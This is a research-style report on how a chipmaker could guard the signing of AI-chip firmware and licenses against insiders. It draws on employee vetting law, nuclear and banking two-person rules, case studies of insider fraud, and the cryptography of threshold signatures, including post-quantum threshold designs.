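The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that false results harmed an estimated 400,000 workers a year before the Act passed. The ban does not cover government employers. If a federal regulator approved operating licenses, as Petrie prefers, it could therefore polygraph its licensing officers, while a chipmaker whose staff did the same work generally could not.

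An exception for investigations lets a company that has suffered a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access and is reasonably suspected. The company must explain its grounds in writing, and it cannot dismiss someone for failing or refusing the test unless it has other evidence. The exception makes statistical sense. If an inquiry has narrowed the suspects to 20 people, one of whom is guilty, about one in five failed tests would be correct at the Council's sensitive setting, compared with one in 201 in general screening. Most polygraph research also concerns specific incidents rather than screening.

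Background checks are legal, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act sets conditions when an outside firm carries them out. The employer must tell the person about the check in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting or dismissing anyone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. An outside investigation of suspected misconduct does not need permission, so a chipmaker would not have to warn a suspect. Some states also restrict the use of credit records. California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, generally bans this but exempts some jobs, including those with access to trade secrets.

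The Americans with Disabilities Act lets employers ask current staff about their health only when the questions relate to the job and serve a business necessity. A yearly psychological interview for everyone who approves firmware would be hard to defend under that standard, unless a new law required it.

A company can usually obey both export controls and discrimination law when it considers a candidate's nationality. Under export controls, showing restricted technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which may require a license. Immigration law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, and civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin. The export rules do not require a license for anyone in the groups that immigration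 law protects. A company may ask whether a candidate needs an export license, but it may not reject everyone born in China.

In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents, such as showing a foreign passport. A chipmaker that relied on nationality to screen staff would also overlook people like Williams, a citizen of a close American ally.

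### Staff in Taiwan and Europe

A global chipmaker cannot apply the same vetting policy in every country. In Taiwan, where prosecutors accuse an Nvidia manager of approving a false customer, employment rules treat financial records, criminal records, background checks, loyalty tests and polygraph tests as private information. An employer may ask for this information only to the extent that a legitimate, job-related purpose requires it. A check on someone who approves large chip orders could well meet that standard, but a check on all staff probably would not.

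In the European Union, data protection law allows a company to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law permits it. An employee's consent is often not enough, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. A company with approvers in different countries might therefore have to vet two people to different standards for the same firmware release. It could instead keep signing authority in countries where it can check people properly, but that might put the authority in one office under one boss.

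### Monitoring, money and help

The case for continuous monitoring is that people change, as Williams did. The chipmaker can monitor what staff do on its own systems without examining their private lives. It can set alerts for specific acts that it can then investigate, such as connecting a portable drive to a protected network or requesting a signature at an unusual hour. Each alert must go to someone other than the administrator it concerns, or a super user like Williams could suppress it.

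Financial disclosure reaches further into private life. The military programs look for unpaid debts and unexplained wealth, and a yearly statement might deter some employees or reveal a problem that a recruiter could exploit. But a corrupt employee can leave out a cryptocurrency account. Honest employees would have to tell the company about things like a divorce settlement or a relative's debts, and a blackmailer who stole those records could use them. It seems better to require only that staff with signing authority declare outside income and any financial ties to customers or resellers, and to let investigators ask for more when they have a specific reason.

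Strict oversight can also be counterproductive. GAO reported that 2014 reviews of the American nuclear forces found the reliability programs too complex, with inspections so frequent and intrusive that units focused on passing them rather than on whether their people were reliable. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could drive away skilled people, and a firmware engineer can usually find another job more easily than a missile officer can.

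Support for staff in trouble costs less and does less harm. The HRP's rule on pay is worth copying. An employee who is ill, in debt or under threat could give up signing authority for a few weeks without losing salary or having to explain the reason to colleagues. People are more likely to ask for help if asking does not end their careers. The company would need enough trained replacements to make this routine.

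Before the Energy Department adds a job to its Human Reliability Program (HRP), managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the addition unnecessary. A chipmaker could start similarly by removing signing access from everyone who can work without it, and reserve its most intrusive checks for the few who still need that access.

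## How well do two-person rules work in nuclear and banking practice?

Vetting cannot reliably show which of a chipmaker's few signers would take a bribe, so the alternative is to never rely on one person. Organizations that guard nuclear weapons, military codes and bank payments have tried this for decades. Dual control requires two authorized people to act together. Two-person integrity is stricter, because nobody may ever be alone with the protected item and each person must be able to recognize a wrong act by the other.

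Nobody knows how often two-person rules have stopped an insider, because abandoned thefts are rarely reported. Failures are better documented, and in several of them a two-person rule was formally in place but the second person did not really check anything.

### Two people at every weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), as amended in May 2021, requires at least two authorized people at any operation with a nuclear weapon unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step, so a guard who knows nothing about warheads does not count as the second person for a maintenance job.

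The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aims to ensure that a "lone individual" cannot perform a wrong act on a weapon or a critical component. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where two people must be present during any task. The Air Force requires both to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program and trained in nuclear safety and security. An emergency that threatens people or the weapon's security can justify breaking the rule, but a war-plan exercise cannot.

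The layout of missile silos enforces the two-person rule because the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

A Department of Defense directive also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections against unauthorized use. A chipmaker could similarly bar the engineers who know best how to disable the license check from approving firmware releases. Those engineers are also the best judges of the code, so they could still review it if someone else gives the final approval.

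The nuclear comparison holds best for the physical parts of a signing system, such as a backup copy of the key or the HSM itself, because two people in a room can watch each other's hands. It is weaker for approving a firmware image, because each person looks at a screen and can't see what the computer actually sends to the HSM.

### The Walker spy ring and secret keys

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1967. The Navy encrypted its messages with machines whose settings changed regularly according to printed key lists. Walker often had charge of these lists and could photograph them when no one else was present. With the lists, the Soviet Union could read American messages without breaking the ciphers.

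Walker left the Navy in 1976 but continued spying through a friend, Jerry Whitworth, also a Navy communications specialist. Walker later recruited his brother and his son. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, after his former wife reported him.

After the arrests, two-person integrity became standard for the military's top-secret keys. Custodians typically store them behind two locks, and nobody knows both combinations. While a key is out of the safe, two authorized people must keep it and each other in view.

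This rule would probably have made Walker's spying much harder to sustain. His accomplices mostly worked in other places, so he would have needed a new partner at each posting, and any colleague he approached might have reported him. Whitworth would have had the same problem.

A signing key in an HSM is harder to copy than a printed list. The danger arises when staff create the key, back it up or move it to another HSM. They do this rarely, so a chipmaker can easily have two or more people present every time.

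### What auditors found at the NSA

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million sensitive documents. The NSA responded with 40 security measures, including one that required two-person access to data centers and machine rooms. In June 2015 the agency told two congressional committees that it had completed 34 of them.

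The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the measures and found that the NSA had only partly implemented two-person access. Staff followed consistent procedures to authorize entry to the rooms, but the auditors found some server racks inside unlocked at three of the four sites they visited. Much of the released report is blacked out, so the public can't tell whether anyone had been in the rooms alone.

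An unlocked rack weakens the rule because two people who enter a room together can then work at opposite ends of it. A chipmaker could make the same mistake by requiring two people to enter the room with the HSM but letting either of them use it alone.

The NSA's count of completed measures was also unreliable. The agency reported cutting the number of users with special privileges but could not show how many there had been before. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, it had used a manually kept spreadsheet that it no longer had, and the number of privileged users later rose. The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently and that no set of measures could eliminate the risk. Both points are fair, but a regulator who asks a chipmaker about dual control should test the physical access controls in person, as the auditors did.

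### Why a second checker may look less carefully

A second person can also make the first less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, because an extra guard might be working for the attackers, each guard may make less effort when others are there, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman applied the point about effort to checkers, arguing that each one is less thorough when there are more of them.

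The first reason matters less for signatures, because a corrupt approver cannot complete a two-person signature alone, whereas one corrupt guard may be enough to let attackers in. The second reason applies fully. A licensing officer may skim a request because a colleague will also check it, while the colleague assumes that the officer has read it.

Sagan illustrated the effect with a guard who is 75% effective when alone, and who loses 15 percentage points for each colleague added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on the real size of the effect. He tried a gentler version in which each new colleague multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The same arithmetic works for approvers who can each refuse a bad request. The chance that at least one of them catches it would be:

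| Approvers | No loss of effort | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 0% | 91% |

A second approver helps in every column, but a third approver adds little or nothing in the last two columns. Bunn thought Sagan's collapse to zero was implausible because many facilities worldwide rely on large guard forces. He also pointed out that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

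Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* builds Sagan's reasons into a computer simulation. In the simulation, disloyal guards made security worse as the force grew, and reduced effort made it worse still. Overconfidence alone did not make security worse. But the simulation depends on assumptions much like Sagan's, so it can't show how strong these effects are in real life.

A case from 2007 suggests that several layers of checks can all fail at once. That August, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about a day and a half. Several teams should have checked the missiles before takeoff, but they skipped or shortened their checks. The bomber's navigator looked only at the missiles under one wing, and those had no live warheads.

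One remedy is to give the two approvers different jobs, so that neither can assume the other has done the same work. For a firmware release, one could confirm that the image matches the reviewed code and the other that the license check still works.

### When both people give way

A two-person rule can fail even when both people are honest, because both can be coerced. In December 2004, robbers took about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. As Bunn and Sagan describe in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), robbers disguised as police officers went to the homes of two bank officials, seized their families and forced both men to help. Prosecutors later accused one of the men of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

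The robbers had to know whom to threaten. If a signing system chose its two approvers shortly before each signature, criminals would not know which families to seize. A delay before signing would make the crime even harder.

Insiders also conspire without threats. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in which about 10% involved insider conspiracies. The figure does not show how many of the crimes needed more than one person, so it is not the probability that two approvers will collude. But it suggests that managers underrate the danger. In a survey of nuclear security experts, none called a group of insiders a highly credible threat.

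Employees also learn when a check is not working. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff turned off a sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because work in the next building triggered it, so any insider planning a theft would have known which day to choose. The equivalent at a chipmaker might be the night before a major release, when a tired manager approves everything in the queue.

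Tests of the rule can also mislead. At the American nuclear site Y-12, the security contractor told its guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The contractor earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. If a chipmaker tests its approvers with deliberately improper requests, neither the approvers nor their managers should know when to expect one.

### How banks divide keys and payments

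Banks apply dual control to two different things, the secret keys that protect card PINs and the payments that staff make every day.

The payment card industry's PIN security rules require dual control and split knowledge for keys. Split knowledge means dividing a secret so that no one person knows or can rebuild the whole. Suppose the key is the binary number 1101, though real keys are much longer. The bank picks a random number, say 0110, as the first component. It then makes a second component, 1011, that differs from the first wherever the key has a 1. Together the two give back the key, but either one alone is compatible with all 16 possible four-digit keys. If the bank had cut the key in half instead, each holder would have known two of the digits and had only four possibilities left to try.

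The custodians load the key into an HSM at a key ceremony, which typically goes like this:

1. Each custodian takes one component from a separate safe, in a numbered bag that should show any tampering.
2. A witness compares the bag numbers with the record from the last ceremony.
3. The custodians enter their components one at a time, without letting the others see.
4. The HSM combines the components and displays a check value, a short code that confirms the key is correct without revealing it.
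5. The custodians seal the components in new bags, and everyone signs the record.

The bags offer only modest protection. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, in which researchers could defeat every type, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspection detecting it. The separate safes therefore matter more than the seals.

The PIN rules also say that custodians who could rebuild a key between them must not report directly to the same manager, except in organizations too small to avoid it. Without this rule, one manager could order two subordinates to bring their components to the same room.

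Banks use a rule called maker-checker for payments. One employee, the maker, enters the transaction, and another, the checker, compares it with the supporting documents before releasing it. Many banks also rotate staff between posts and make those in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year, as American regulators have long recommended. A fraud that needs daily attention may come to light when someone else does the work. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, took only four days off in 2007. The bank discovered his unauthorized trades in January 2008 and lost €4.9 billion closing them.

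Forced leave would be less effective against a false entry in a chipmaker's customer record. If the license server renews licenses automatically, the insider doesn't have to maintain the fraud each day, so it can continue while they are on leave. The person covering for them would have to recheck a sample of old entries as well as handle new requests.

### The guarantees at Punjab National Bank

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion at a single branch in Mumbai. The total later rose to about $2 billion. The fraud involved letters of undertaking, in which the bank promised to repay an importer's foreign loan if the importer did not.

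Normally the branch would have checked the customer's credit limit or taken a deposit, and recorded the guarantee in the bank's main accounting system. It would then have sent the guarantee through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The lender, often an overseas branch of another Indian bank, would have paid out the money because it trusted the SWIFT message.

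According to the bank and Indian investigators, deputy manager Gokulnath Shetty and a junior colleague, Manoj Kharat, sent the messages without the deposits or the accounting entries. Shetty is accused of issuing more than 1,200 improper guarantees from 2011 to 2017. The guarantees went to companies linked to the jewelers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi, who have both denied wrongdoing. When loans fell due, new guarantees raised the money to repay them.

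The SWIFT system had a maker-checker rule. Investigators say the two men worked together to get around it, and some press reports described colleagues sharing passwords. In either case, the lender received a message that looked as if the bank had properly approved it.

Several other controls could have exposed the guarantees:

- The SWIFT terminal had no link to the accounting system, so it could send a guarantee that the bank had never recorded. Nobody effectively compared the two sets of records.
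- Shetty stayed in the same job for about seven years, although bank policy called for rotation after about three.
- Many of the guarantees ran for up to a year, but Indian rules allowed only 90 days for imports of precious stones. The lenders could have questioned this.
- India's central bank said it had warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016.

Shetty retired in May 2017. In January 2018 the companies asked for new guarantees, and his successors wanted a full cash deposit. The companies replied that they had never needed one before. The staff searched the accounts, found no record of the earlier guarantees, and uncovered the fraud.

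His retirement had the same effect as a long forced leave. A two-week leave might not have been enough, because the guarantees lasted up to a year and did not need renewing every fortnight. The central bank then told banks to connect SWIFT to their accounting systems by the end of April 2018 and banned letters of undertaking.

An operating license resembles these guarantees, because the chip would accept the signature and could not check whether anyone had recorded an approval. An improper license would be harder to discover, though, because unlike a bank guarantee it creates no debt that somebody must eventually pay. A chipmaker would therefore have even more reason to connect its approval system to the HSM, so that the HSM receives a request only when a matching approval exists.

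### Postbank's master key on paper

Employees of Postbank, the banking arm of South Africa's post office, stole the bank's master key, whereas the Punjab National Bank insiders misused a system without stealing a key. The Sunday Times' *Postbank forced to replace 12-million bank cards after employees steal 'master key'* (2020) reported from leaked internal documents that someone had printed the key unencrypted at the bank's old data center in Pretoria.

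The reports give different dates for the theft of the key. GroundUp's *Postbank security breach highlights SASSA’s failures* places the printing in July 2018, during the bank's data center move, while FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* places the theft in December. From March to December 2019, the thieves used the key to make more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions, mostly on the cards of social grant recipients.

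Postbank's master encryption key was a 36-digit code. According to internal documents quoted in Finextra's *Rogue Postbank employees steal master encryption key*, anyone who had it could read and rewrite account balances and change the information on any of the bank's 12 million cards. The thieves took more than $3.2 million, and nobody noticed for months.

Postbank expected to spend about $58 million replacing the cards, which was roughly 18 times what the thieves stole but less than $5 a card. Each AI chip with a hardwired key would cost far more to replace, and smugglers would not hand theirs in.

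A printout of the full key defeats split knowledge, because anyone who picks it up has every part. Cryptomathic, which sells key management systems, noted that it was not known whether Postbank's key handling met the card industry's standards. The data center move may be part of why the key was printed. Staff moving equipment under time pressure have an obvious reason to want a simple backup, and so would staff at a chipmaker that was replacing its HSMs or changing data centers.

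Postbank later lost R89.4 million (about $6 million) in a separate theft. According to an internal report, the bank had informed South Africa's central bank of the theft, but the central bank told Daily Maverick (2022) that it was not aware of any breach. A regulator may not learn of a company's failures if it depends on the company to report them.

### The chance that two people fail together

Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 1% chance of being corruptible. If two approvers are independent, the chance that both are corruptible is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

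If a tenth of each person's 1% risk comes from something they share, such as a corrupt boss or a gang that can threaten both, there is a 0.1% chance that both fail together. The remaining 0.9% is independent for each person, so the chance that both fail for separate reasons is 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% for two fully independent people.

Engineers use the same calculation for backup equipment, where they call one event that disables several parts a common-cause failure. With *k* approvers, an individual risk of *p* and a shared fraction *b*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

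*b* × *p* + ((1 − *b*) × *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Approvers | Nothing shared | 5% of the risk shared | 10% of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.059% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.050% | 0.100% |

If 10% of the risk comes from causes that affect all approvers at once, adding a third approver hardly improves on two. Halving that shared risk, for example by giving the two approvers different bosses, helps much more. The real share is unknown, and it may be far above 10% for two friends in the same office.

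The risk also grows with the number of people allowed to approve, because ten people can form 45 different pairs while five can form only 10. If each person independently has the same illustrative 1% chance of being corruptible, the chance that at least two of the ten are corruptible is about 0.43%. If those two can find each other and choose to work together, the risk is about 43 times the 0.01% for a single fixed pair. With five people, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The nuclear manual has a similar instruction for units to use as few people as the operation allows.

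Random pairing removes much of this advantage. If two of the ten are corrupt and the system picks both approvers, the chance that it picks those two is one in 45. If one of them makes the request and the system picks only the second person, the chance that it picks the other is one in nine. An insider could improve those odds by withdrawing each request that goes to an honest colleague and trying again, so the system should not allow withdrawals without an investigation.

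### What a second approval needs

Approvers who look independent on an organization chart may not be independent in practice. In the Taiwan case, Nvidia and Supermicro each checked the server order, but prosecutors say the same Supermicro manager helped the buyers with both checks. A chipmaker should choose approvers from different departments and locations, and make sure they do not get all their information from the same person or computer.

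The second person must also be able to judge the request. An approver who sees only a hash cannot tell a normal firmware image from one without the license check. The approver needs to calculate the hash of the approved release on a separate machine and understand what the release is supposed to change. For operating licenses, the approver needs evidence about the customer that did not come from the requester. The approver must also be free to refuse, even if a senior manager is waiting for the release.

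Random pairing requires enough trained people to cover illness and holidays, which conflicts with keeping the group small. Five or six people might be a reasonable compromise for firmware, because releases are infrequent. An urgent security fix is a poor reason to drop the second approver, since an insider could invent an emergency. The company could instead keep two people on call.

Finally, nobody should be able to use another person's login. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommends strict password and account rules as well as separation of duties. Separation of duties depends on those rules because a signing system counts accounts rather than people. Brad Pearce took over the accounts of former colleagues at Avaya, and an administrator who could do that at a chipmaker could supply both approvals alone. Adding an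 approver or resetting an approver's login should therefore require two people as well.

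## Should the second person be enforced by cryptography or by procedure?

A two-person rule in a manual works only while people follow it. The NSA required two people in its server rooms, and auditors still found unlocked racks there. A chipmaker could instead build its signing system so that one person's approval achieves nothing. It has three main options:

- Under a written procedure, a witness must be present at every signing, but the HSM itself would sign for anyone with the right login.
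- With an HSM quorum, the HSM stays locked until enough people, say three out of five, insert their smart cards. The whole key is inside the HSM.
- With a threshold signature, each holder's device keeps one share of the key. Any three of the five devices can sign together, and the whole key need never exist in one place.

In each arrangement, some people could still defeat the rule alone:

| Person | Written procedure | HSM quorum | Threshold signature |
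|---|---|---|---|
| HSM administrator | Yes, by signing when nobody is watching | Only if one administrator can lower the quorum or issue new cards | No, if each share has a different administrator |
| Backup holder | Yes, if the backup contains the whole key in usable form | Yes, if one person can restore the backup to another HSM | Only with backups of enough shares |
| Person who set up the key | Yes, by keeping a copy | No, if the HSM generated the key inside itself | Yes, if that person split an existing key; no, if the holders generated it jointly |
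| Software supplier | Yes, by changing what gets signed | Yes, in the same way, or through the HSM's own firmware | Yes, if all the holders use its software |

The software supplier is the hardest to exclude.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) converts website names into numerical addresses, and a single root key is used to verify the other keys that protect it from forgery. IANA, which manages the root key, combines a written procedure with an HSM quorum. It usually holds four signing ceremonies a year, each typically covering three months of operational keys, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

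A month or two beforehand, Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the DNS, sends IANA a file of public keys to sign. The ceremony then goes roughly like this:

1. The administrator enters with a witness. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lets the administrator pass the first three security barriers alone, but not enter the ceremony room or the safe room.
2. Two safe controllers, who keep their combinations secret, open two safes. One contains the HSMs and a laptop, and the other contains smart cards in locked deposit boxes.
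3. Outside volunteers called crypto officers help to open the boxes. Each box needs two physical keys, one from IANA and one from an officer.
4. Three officers' cards activate the HSM.
5. Staff start the laptop from a disc that nobody can alter. A Verisign representative reads out the file's hash so that everyone can compare it with the one on the screen, and the HSM signs.
6. Staff seal the equipment and cards in new tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

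According to Filip's *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (2023), IANA alternates its key ceremonies between sites in Virginia and California, and each site has its own group of seven crypto officers. Cameras record the whole ceremony. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) explains that the officers do not work for IANA, its parent organization ICANN, or Verisign. No manager at those organizations can therefore order them to take part. One officer wrote in LACNIC's *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key* that the HSM "cannot work without us".

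Each HSM still holds the whole key. The HSMs never connect to a network and can erase the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). An encrypted backup is stored on a smart card in the equipment safe, and seven more volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts it.

A chipmaker could copy most of this for firmware, which it signs fairly rarely. Outside officers would be less useful, though. The DNS keys are public, so anyone can check afterward what the officers signed. A chipmaker's firmware is confidential, so outsiders would see only its hash and could confirm little more than that the staff followed the steps.

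### Splitting a key with small numbers

In the earlier banking example, both components were needed to rebuild the key. With Shamir secret sharing, the key can be rebuilt even if some holders are absent.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to rebuild it. All the arithmetic uses the numbers 0 to 10 and wraps around like a clock, so 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1. The company picks a random number, say 3, and gives person *x* the share 7 + 3*x*:

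- Person 1 gets 10.
- Person 2 gets 13, which wraps around to 2.
- Person 3 gets 16, which wraps around to 5.

The shares lie on a straight line, and the key is the line's value at *x* = 0. Persons 1 and 2 can find it by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 20 − 2 = 18, and 18 wraps around to 7. Person 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because a share of 10 could come from any key from 0 to 10, depending on the random number. To require three people, the company would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

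Secret sharing protects a stored key well. But to sign with it, the holders must rebuild the key on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy it.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of the signing key to calculate a partial signature, and only the partial signatures leave the holders' devices. The easiest example is RSA, a signature method that Nvidia's chips already use. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how a security processor in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips (which include the H100 and B300) checks an RSA signature on firmware at startup.

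Suppose an RSA key has the public numbers 33 and 3 and the private number 7. To sign a hash of 2, the signer calculates 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. The chip cubes 29, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid.

The private number can be split into 2 and 5. The first holder calculates 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 and the second 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. Multiplying these gives 128, and so the same signature, 29. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the shares from the partial signatures, but with real key sizes that is infeasible. This version needs both holders, but others combine the idea with Shamir's so that any three of five can sign.

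The chip receives an ordinary signature, which contains no record of how many people produced it. A chipmaker could therefore adopt threshold signing for chips it has already sold.

Another widely used family, Schnorr signatures, has a published threshold protocol called FROST. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, set out its two rounds:

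1. Each participating holder picks secret random numbers and sends a commitment to them, a value that fixes the numbers without revealing them.
2. A coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder hashes these together with the public key to get a number called the challenge, then calculates a partial signature from the challenge, the random numbers and the key share. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures.

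With the Shamir shares from before, suppose persons 1 and 2 pick the random numbers 4 and 9 and the challenge is 3. (FROST uses two random numbers per person, to block an attack across several signing sessions.) Person 1's share counts double, so the first partial signature is 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 64, which wraps around to 9. Person 2's share counts negatively, so the second is 9 − 3 × 2 = 3. The sum is 12, which wraps around to 1. Someone with the whole key, 7, would get the same answer, because the random numbers add up to 13, which wraps around to 2, and 2 + 3 × 7 = 23 wraps around to 1.

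A dishonest coordinator cannot forge a signature without enough holders, but it can send all of them the wrong message, and they will sign it unless they check it.

### How many holders?

A higher threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes it more likely that too few people are available to sign. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of being corruptible and a 5% chance of being absent on any given day. A 3-of-5 arrangement has ten possible groups of three, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being entirely corruptible, so the total risk of collusion is about 0.001%. The chance that at least three holders are absent on a given day, leaving too few to sign, is about 0.12%.

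| Holders needed | Enough are corruptible | Too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.003% | 0.0006% |

The 3-of-5 arrangement is better than 2-of-3 on both counts. With one signing per working day, it would have too few people available about once every three and a half years. The 3-of-7 rule at each DNS site favors availability. All these figures assume that the holders are independent, and a shared boss or holiday could easily make the real risks higher.

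If three of the five keyholders permanently lose their shares and there is no backup, the company can never sign firmware with that key again, even to fix a security flaw. The company needs backups, but one person must not be able to collect enough of them to sign.

### Why post-quantum keys are harder to split

A large enough quantum computer could calculate an RSA or Schnorr private key from the public key, so governments are moving to signature methods that should resist such machines. Firmware is especially urgent because a chip often cannot change how it checks signatures, according to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). For American national security systems, the NSA allows two hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS, and a newer method, ML-DSA. All equipment in those systems should be capable of quantum resistance by 2030, according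 to Stern (2026).

These rules do not cover AI chips for ordinary customers, but chipmakers are preparing anyway. Nvidia helped to found Caliptra, an open-source security module for data-center chips. Caliptra supported LMS in its first version and added ML-DSA in version 2.0, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025).

A hash-based private key is a large collection of one-time keys. In the simplest scheme, a one-time key contains two secret numbers for each digit of a binary hash, one for 0 and one for 1, and the signature reveals the matching number for each digit. If a signer uses the same one-time key for the hashes 0110 and 0011, an attacker has enough numbers to sign 0010 and 0111 as well. A real hash is much longer, so the attacker would have to search for a file with a suitable hash, but each reuse makes the search easier. LMS is more compact but has the same weakness.

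The signer must keep a record of used keys. The NSA recommends keeping this record in hardware such as an HSM and ensuring that backups cannot cause reuse. Otherwise, an insider could restore an old backup and get the HSM to use a key twice.

Hash-based keys are also difficult to split. Partial RSA and Schnorr signatures combine by multiplication or addition, but a hash function scrambles its input, so partial results do not combine. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, do not expect an efficient general solution. They suggest that holders could instead receive shares of every one-time key in advance. That might be practical for firmware, because a chip model may need only a few hundred signatures in its lifetime.

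ML-DSA looks more promising because its equation resembles Schnorr's, but the numbers in an ML-DSA signature must stay small. A signer discards any attempt whose numbers are too large, since it could reveal something about the key, and tries again. ML-DSA-87, the version the NSA requires, takes an average of 3.85 attempts per signature.

This causes two problems for a group. Multiplying shares, as in the Shamir example, can make the numbers too large. The holders also have to agree to discard an attempt without showing it to one another. If each holder's part passes half the time, all three holders' parts will pass only one time in eight.

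### Threshold ML-DSA in late 2026

Researchers now have working designs for splitting an ML-DSA key among several holders. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, presents Mithril, which lets up to six holders produce standard ML-DSA signatures. If any three of five holders must be able to sign, Mithril splits the key into ten pieces that add up to it and gives each piece to a different group of three. Any three holders together have all ten pieces, while any two are missing exactly one.

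When three of five key holders must sign together using the weakest version of ML-DSA, each holder exchanges about 74 kilobytes per attempt, and at least half the attempts succeed. Each attempt takes about two milliseconds of computing. In tests across several continents, the slowest signing attempt took about three-quarters of a second. The amount of data grows quickly with more holders, reaching up to 70 megabytes per attempt for eight.

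At this rate, computers could handle even the 20 million licenses a day in the earlier example. Each holder would need to exchange up to about three terabytes a day and keep roughly one processor core busy. But people could not examine that many requests.

A company can also use Mithril to split an existing ML-DSA key, but this weakens the key by an estimated 7 to 12 bits. At 12 bits, an attack would take about one four-thousandth as much work, which is still an enormous amount. It is safer for the holders to generate a new key together.

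Other designs make different compromises:

- Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, in *Quorus*, allow any number of holders but assume that most of those taking part are honest. To withstand two corrupt signers, Quorus needs five participants, while Mithril needs three.
- *TALUS* (2026) moves the most awkward check to before the message arrives. The holders test random numbers in advance and keep the roughly 32% that are usable.
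- Silence Laboratories' *Pebble*, from a company that develops threshold signing, argues that Mithril's security proof relies on a few assumptions and heuristics, which its own design avoids.

NIST is still collecting proposals. By mid-October 2026 it had heard three rounds of preview talks, for which it says teams submitted 60 written proposals. These include Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, as well as Haystack and TALH, which are for hash-based signatures. The original deadline for complete submissions was October 19, and as of November 20 NIST had not confirmed a new one. It plans an initial report in about 2027, so a formal standard is probably years away.

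A chip would accept a threshold ML-DSA signature without waiting for that standard, because it looks like any other ML-DSA signature. The chipmaker's choice between LMS and ML-DSA matters more, since a chip that accepts only LMS may rule out practical threshold signing for its whole life. The chip could instead require two signatures, made with keys held by different people or organizations. This works with any signature method, but the chipmaker has to design it into the chip from the start.

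### What three signers approved at Bybit

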